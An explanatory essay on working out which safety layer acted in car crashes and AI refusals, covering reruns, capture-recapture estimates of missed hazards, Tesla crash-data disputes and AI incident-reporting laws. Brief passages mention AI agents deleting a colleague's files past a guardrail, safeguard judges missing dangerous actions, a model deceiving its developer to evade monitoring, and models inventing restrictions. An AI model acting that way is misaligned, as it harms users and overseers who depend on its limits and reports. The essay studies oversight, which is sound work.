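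For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its driver starts braking at 5 metres per second squared, 48 metres from a stopped van. The car stops 8 metres short of the van. Its automatic emergency braking (AEB) is set to act only when avoiding the van would require at least 7 metres per second squared. At the start the car needs only about 4, and this figure falls as the driver brakes, so AEB's shadow verdict is "no need to brake" throughout. If the driver had done nothing, AEB would have acted at about 29 metres and, braking at 9 metres per second squared, stopped the car 6 metres short. The shadow verdict therefore doesn't show that AEB would have failed to prevent a collision.

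*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) reruns the same simulated world with only the car's action changed, to find out what another action would have led to.

### Running the event again

How much a rerun can establish depends on which parts of the world respond to the change. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares three arrangements, each relying on a different assumption.

| Type of test | Other road users | Sensor data | What engineers must assume |
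|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Repeat the recording | From the recording | The car's new choice changes nothing it detects |
| Hybrid, as in DriveE2E | Repeat the recording | Generated for the car's new position | Nobody would have reacted differently |
| Closed-loop | Controlled by software | Generated for the car's new position | The software reacts as people would |

An open-loop test can show whether a detector would have noticed the van at a particular moment, but not whether the car would have stopped.

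Assumptions about the driver can matter as much as assumptions about traffic. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a driver with a reaction time of 1 second prevented 78% of the accidents caused by false lane curves, while a driver with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. An investigator who claims that a driver would have avoided a crash without AEB should therefore give results for a range of reaction times.

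AI systems are easier to rerun because there is no physical world to rebuild, but their outputs can vary from one run to the next. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by rerunning a step many times and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The original action also needs to be rerun, as a baseline. Suppose an agent deleted a colleague's files after a guardrail allowed the command. The files are lost in 80 of 100 reruns with nothing changed, and in 10 of 100 reruns with the guardrail's verdict changed to "block". The block reduces losses by 70 percentage points, not the 90 we would get by assuming that the original action always leads to the loss.

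An unchanged rerun can also reveal that the saved state is missing something, such as a file or a setting. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this first by examining which reconstructed cases are fit for analysis.

A rerun meant to test attribution has to match the original at every layer, not just in its final decisions. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran BARBICAN on a second machine, the classifier reversed 166 of its verdicts, but only two of the system's 25,000 final decisions changed.

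Even a perfect rerun may not identify the layer that failed. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, gives credit for finding a change that would have prevented the failure, and notes that this change need not address the earliest cause. If a model deletes files, for example, blocking the deletion would have saved them, but the model may have misread its instructions ten steps earlier.

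### Estimating what every layer missed

None of these methods directly counts the hazards that every layer missed. Capture-recapture, a technique for estimating the size of a population from overlapping incomplete lists, can sometimes estimate them. Suppose one layer flags n₁ true hazards, another flags n₂, and m are on both lists. If the layers detect hazards independently, the second layer should flag the same share of the first layer's hazards as of all hazards, so m/n₁ = n₂/N, where N is the total. Rearranging gives:

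N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one layer flags 80 hazards, the other flags 60, and both flag 48, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the layers flagged 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different hazards, so both missed an estimated 8. This method requires both layers to evaluate every case, which in a sequence requires shadow evaluation. Otherwise no hazard can be flagged by both layers, and the formula would divide by zero.

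The estimate is rough because the counts are small. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 92 to 108 hazards, so the layers may have missed anywhere from none to 16. If every group had ten times as many hazards, the estimate would be 80 missed, with a range of about 55 to 105.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose another 25 hazards were hidden in images, and both layers read only text. The three counts and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the true total would be 125 and the layers would have missed 33.

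Yang's results for AI agent safeguards show how large this error can be, because Yang knew there were 560 dangerous actions. The published miss rates are enough to apply the formula, which isn't part of Yang's study.

| Pair of layers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 485 and 501 | 433 | 561 | 8 | 7 |
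| Two judges | 501 and 501 | 471 | 533 | 2 | 29 |

The estimate is almost exact for the rules and the judge, whose misses showed no correlation. For the two judges, it accounts for only 2 of the 29 missed actions. A developer who didn't know the true total would have no warning that the second estimate was wrong, and would probably find it more reassuring than the first.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found the same pattern when using capture-recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. Each test run had over 300 actions, and the software that delivered two of the logs was shut down partway through. A third record showed what the actions had changed by the end of the run. With all three records, the 95% range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With just the two logs, which had lost data in the same outage,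 the range contained the true count in 10 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low.

The 277 runs exclude 23 that broke the test's timing or other rules, in most cases apparently because the laptop had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. More seriously, the method can fail without any sign in its results. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that the final record couldn't show. The range then contained the truth only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the method's conditions by reviewing how the system was built.

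False alarms usually raise the estimate. If the first layer also flags 20 harmless cases and the second flags 30 different ones, the formula gives 100 × 90 / 48, or about 188 hazards instead of 100. Reviewers therefore have to examine all 142 flagged cases and remove the 50 false alarms before the calculation. They also have to match the two lists accurately, because a hazard listed under different identifiers is counted as two, which makes m too small.

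### Choosing a method and a sample size

The four questions about a safe stop or a refusal need different tests.

| Question | Most useful method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer acted first? | Fault injection, to measure how often the log gets it right | Covers only the hazards that engineers stage |
| Which layer changed the outcome? | A rerun with one layer's verdict or braking replaced | The rerun may not match the original |
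| Did the primary layer fail? | Shadow evaluation with human review, plus capture-recapture for unseen misses | The layers may share blind spots |
| What would have happened without a layer? | Closed-loop simulation, or shadow evaluation for a single AI request | People might have reacted differently |

Fault injection needs the fewest naturally occurring cases because engineers can create as many faults as they want. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives this as a main reason for the method, since many faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to wait for. As with miss rates, about 300 runs without an error can show that a log is wrong about a layer less than 1% of the time. Each layer needs its own set of runs, so a car with three layers needs about 900.

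Shadow evaluation of real traffic needs a very large sample when harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the first layer misses 5% of those, it misses one harmful request for every 20,000 requests it receives. A random sample would need about 600,000 requests to contain 30 misses, which is too many for people to read.

Reviewers can reduce the work by reading every request that any layer flagged and a random 1 in 100 of the rest. Each harmful request in the random sample then represents about 100. If the sample contains two, the estimate is 200 harmful requests that every layer missed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 720.

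Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. Singh reports that safety language made invented restrictions 15.6 times as common, but the baseline is a single response out of 396. The true baseline rate could plausibly be from under 0.01% to 1.4%, so the results are good evidence of an increase but not of its size.

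## Who should be able to read the log?

Even a complete log that passes every test is useless to someone who can't read it. In April 2019, a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, hit a parked SUV and two people. The car recorded the crash and sent the recording to Tesla. The people who sued the company didn't get the recording until after October 2024, when their own experts recovered a copy from the car's computer.

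Most people who want to know which layer acted never see the log, so they depend on what a company or a regulator chooses to publish.

### What the public crash file leaves out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives under its Standing General Order, but companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds a field from the moment a company files a proper claim until the agency's chief counsel rules on it, so a blacked-out field doesn't show that NHTSA agreed with the company's reasons.

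Losing the narrative does the most damage, because no other field has room for whether the driver or automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked.

According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. By October 2026 Electrek had matched nine of Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that the police and local news had described without mentioning driver assistance. It converted each report's time to local time, compared it with the time the police gave, and checked that no other crash that month fitted the place, vehicle and outcome. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

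The open fields added something in every case, but they also left the main question open.

| Crash | What the open fields add | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | "Verified Engaged", 104 mph | Whether the driver was pressing the accelerator |
| Batavia, Illinois | "Verified Engaged", turning left | Whether the system or the driver made the turn |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | "Verified Engaged", 4 mph | Whether the system or the driver went past the stop sign |
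| Moraine, Ohio | "Verified Engaged"; Tesla has video and recorder data | What the video and data contain |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | Engagement "reported", 73 mph | Whether the system was on at all |

Electrek sometimes reads more into these fields than they contain. It writes that the system was engaged "while making the turn" in Batavia, and infers that the car was using Full Self-Driving because ordinary Autopilot can't turn at junctions. But the 30-second rule would also cover a driver who used Autopilot on the approach and then made the turn by hand. The same goes for the stop sign in New Jersey. Electrek may be right about both crashes, but only the withheld fields or the car's data could confirm it.

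Two of Electrek's other statements also need correcting, based on NHTSA's account. Electrek says Tesla has withheld narratives "every single year since 2019", but NHTSA first issued the order in 2021, so 2019 and 2020 must be the years of crashes that Tesla reported later. Since June 2025, towing alone has not made a Level 2 crash reportable, but Electrek still lists it as a trigger.

The Clute crash happened on 20 May 2026, five days after the end of the period NHTSA's page describes, so Electrek must have used a later release. Police thought the driver had suffered a medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* considers three explanations: the system contributed, the recorded speed is wrong, or the driver fell ill and involuntarily pressed the accelerator while the system was on. Pedal data would largely distinguish between them.

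The Next Web offers a possible explanation for the two Teslas that stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona. In the version of Full Self-Driving approved in the Netherlands, a driver who keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention eventually triggers a controlled stop, which can leave the car standing in a live lane. If something similar happened in the US crashes, a fallback layer worked as designed and left the car in the path of a lorry or a pickup. A log that records when this manoeuvre starts would confirm or rule out that explanation.

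NHTSA's staff can evidently see more than the public. When the agency opened an investigation into Teslas passing red lights, it identified six crash reports in which Full Self-Driving had been engaged, a detail the public normally can't see. According to MPR News (2025), the reporting requirement also helped regulators build the case for the 2023 Autopilot recall. Confidential data can therefore lead to enforcement, but outsiders can't check the crashes that the agency decides not to pursue.

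### The companies' case for secrecy

Electrek reports that Tesla justifies its confidentiality claims by saying it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. There is a reasonable argument for this, though Electrek calls it indefensible. A competitor with the software version, location and narrative of nearly 4,000 crashes could work out which versions performed poorly in which situations, without paying for any of the driving. Early narratives can also be wrong, and a company might write more frankly if only the regulator will read them.

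Privacy is a better reason than either. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, but Electrek still identified several of the dead by name. Neighbours could learn from a full narrative that a driver they recognise had a seizure or was holding a phone.

These reasons don't apply equally to all three fields. An exact software version could help a competitor, but whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving isn't secret, since the driver knows which one they turned on. A yes or no about operating conditions reveals little about how the software works. NHTSA could remove personal details from a narrative and still publish who or what steered, braked and accelerated. The other carmakers' openness suggests that companies can tolerate publication, although Tesla reports far more crashes than they do, so a competitor would learn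 more from its narratives.

Leaving the choice to the company also lets it release data when they help and withhold them when they don't. Tesla's head of AI described the driver's pedal input within three days of the Katy crash, and Cruise's early statements about the San Francisco crash included the stop but not the dragging. A fixed list of facts that every company must publish would remove that choice.

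European regulators face the same issue before a system reaches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of European driving data. The Next Web reports that the authority sealed its reasoning as commercial secrets because Tesla had asked for a guarantee that it would. EU countries were due to vote in October on wider approval, and The Next Web objected that hardly anyone outside the Dutch authority had been allowed to read the evidence.

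### The missing recording in Benavides v. Tesla

The Key Largo crash led to the best-documented dispute over who could read a car's data. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

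All three layers were in dispute. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) notes that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so he was overriding Autopilot's speed control, as the driver in Katy did. Tesla (2025) told the court that it had designed AEB to detect only objects in line with the car and in its lane. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have been available on that road.

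They wanted the car's "snapshot" to show what the car had done. A snapshot is a package of data that the Autopilot computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected, processed and commanded. The dates here come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

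| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends its snapshot to Tesla |
| April 2021 | Benavides Leon's family sues |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin asking for the crash data; Tesla finds camera video and some logs, but no snapshot |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no more log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
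| October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers; the plaintiffs' experts then recover the whole snapshot and discover that Tesla had received it |

Tesla said it had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. On this account, the recording was complete, but Tesla couldn't find it because the identifiers didn't lead to it.

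The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had tried to delete the data and had steered a police investigator away from requesting it. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She called the failure negligent, refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

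Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* mistakenly states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. A Florida state judge made that finding in a different wrongful-death case, as Electrek had earlier reported.

Recovering the snapshot took unusual skill, which few families could count on finding. The hacker who helped the plaintiffs find it said in a Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review that it was "obvious the data was there", but this hacker had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart.

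The plaintiffs said the car's logs included two minutes of radar data, which would show that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, that is almost four seconds before impact. But radar can detect a parked vehicle without the software treating it as something to brake for.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The 33% divides legal responsibility between McGee and Tesla but doesn't measure how much each layer contributed to the crash.

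Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had "led the jury astray" with evidence that it had hidden or lost data (Fortune, 2025). Tesla also said in its motion that Bloom had agreed that the company's handling of the data after the crash was too loosely connected to the plaintiffs' injuries to justify punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

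Tesla has appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports the appeal, arguing that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that such verdicts discourage new safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update is the brief of 9 July 2026.

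The two sides' arguments on appeal may not make more crash data public. Marquette University Law School notes that Tesla settled a series of other cases after the verdict. A settlement can end a dispute before outsiders learn what the logs contained.

### Telling users which layer refused

Detailed feedback about which safeguard acted can help people find requests that get past it, so AI companies have a reason for secrecy that carmakers mostly lack. But users who get no explanation can't tell whether to reword a request, appeal or use another product. One solution is to give different people different amounts of detail. Here is how that might work for the invented request in which an output filter blocked an answer about an image.

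| Reader | What they would get | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | "A safety filter withheld this answer", a reference number and a way to appeal | Appeal, or stop rewording the request |
| Business customer | The layer, the stage, a broad category, the filter's version and the reference number | Separate filter blocks from model refusals and software faults |
| Auditor or regulator | The full log, including scores, thresholds and the withheld draft | Decide whether the filter was right and whether the model failed |

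Anthropic's API already gives programmers most of the information the table lists for business customers, so Anthropic would disclose little more by telling its chat users when a classifier has blocked a request.

The Codex user who appealed an automated warning got a reply that identified neither the prompt nor the rule, so they had nothing specific to dispute. The reference number lets a user point to one decision and lets the reviewer find its log entry, without the company having to reveal a threshold.

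A small team can be enough to review appeals. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, blocks 5,000 of them, and 2% of the affected users appeal. At ten minutes each, those 100 appeals take about 17 hours of work a day, or two or three reviewers. Appeals would not give a fair estimate of how often the filter is wrong, though, because people who have done nothing suspicious may be more likely to appeal and many others will give up, so an auditor would still need a random sample of blocks.

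Graded access also depends on the company being honest with the people who get the least detail. It can leave things out of a short explanation, but it shouldn't attribute a filter's decision to the model. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 would have failed even this test, because it would have weakened some answers without telling anyone.

### What AI companies must report

Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but the rules differ in how much they ask about safeguards.

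| Rules | What triggers a report | What the report must cover about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents such as deaths, grave harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | For companies that signed the code, a root-cause analysis that includes failures or circumventions of safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most capable models | Nothing specific; a short, plain description of the incident |
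| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | Nothing specific |

The EU code calls for the information that comes closest to identifying which layer acted. It also calls for signatories to report patterns from their monitoring that are connected with an incident. These patterns can include near misses.

California's law requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the law's other reporting requirements apply only when there has been a death, an injury or a catastrophic harm. Developers normally have 15 days to report in California, and New York's law gives them 72 hours.

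New York nearly had a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 counted the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The version later agreed with the governor largely follows California's definitions.

If a model writes dangerous instructions and the output filter blocks them, the primary layer has failed, but none of these rules would normally require a report because nobody has been hurt. NHTSA's order has the same gap, since it doesn't cover crashes that AEB prevented. Reporting every block would overwhelm regulators with routine cases, but a developer could publish every few months how many requests each layer received and blocked, how often the model had already produced a harmful draft, and how many appeals succeeded.

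The public won't see most incident reports either. California exempts them from its public-records law and will instead publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. SB 53 has a better rule for redactions in the safety documents that developers publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. NHTSA could require a similar explanation for each narrative that a carmaker withholds.

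### Who keeps the record, and for how long

The Key Largo plaintiffs recovered the snapshot from the car because the police had kept its computers. That was partly luck, since insurers often write off badly damaged Teslas. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask that the car be held until they know what happened.

Whoever keeps the hardware also needs to be able to read the data on it. The snapshot was on the car's computer for more than five years before the plaintiffs' experts extracted it. Electrek now asks police forces whether Tesla gave them raw data from a crash or only Tesla's interpretation of it. An investigator who has only the interpretation is relying on Tesla's account, even if the file came from the police.

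A receipt would offer some protection at little cost. After recording an event, a car or an AI service could calculate a hash of the record, the short code described earlier, and send it to an outside custodian with an event number and the time. The custodian couldn't read the record from the hash. But if the company later denied that a record had existed, the receipt would show that one had, and if the company produced an altered record, the hash wouldn't match. If Tesla's servers had issued a receipt when the snapshot arrived in 2019, the plaintiffs could have used it in 2023.

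To protect individual entries, the company can include in each one the hash of the entry before it. Changing or removing an entry then breaks the chain from that point on. For short records, the company should add a random number before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

This makes tampering with the log detectable, but the log can still be wrong. If the software records the driver's braking as AEB's, the hash will match the incorrect entry. Only tests such as fault injection can find that kind of mistake. A receipt also can't restore a record that the company has lost.

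Retention periods are hard to set because disputes develop slowly. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, about as long as the UN's recorder for automated lane keeping has to store its data. Benavides Leon's family sued almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs first asked for the data two years after that. Six months is therefore enough only if, after a crash, an injury or a complaint, the company keeps the relevant records until the matter is resolved.

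An AI service may not know which conversations to keep, because it gets no automatic signal when an answer leads to harm. It could delete the text after a few months, unless someone had appealed or reported harm, and keep the safety layers' verdicts for longer. If a service with a million requests a day recorded a gigabyte of verdicts daily, five years of them would take up less than two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Investigators would then know which layers had acted, though not always whether the verdicts were right.

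Giving a regulator a copy of every record would solve the custody problem but create a worse privacy problem, because one institution would hold a record of where millions of people drove and what they asked. It would be safer for the outside custodian to hold encrypted copies of only the records from crashes, reported injuries and appeals. Opening a record would require two keys, one held by the company and the other by a court or regulator. The law would also need to cover what happens if the company refuses to use its key, because otherwise the company could still block access to the evidence.
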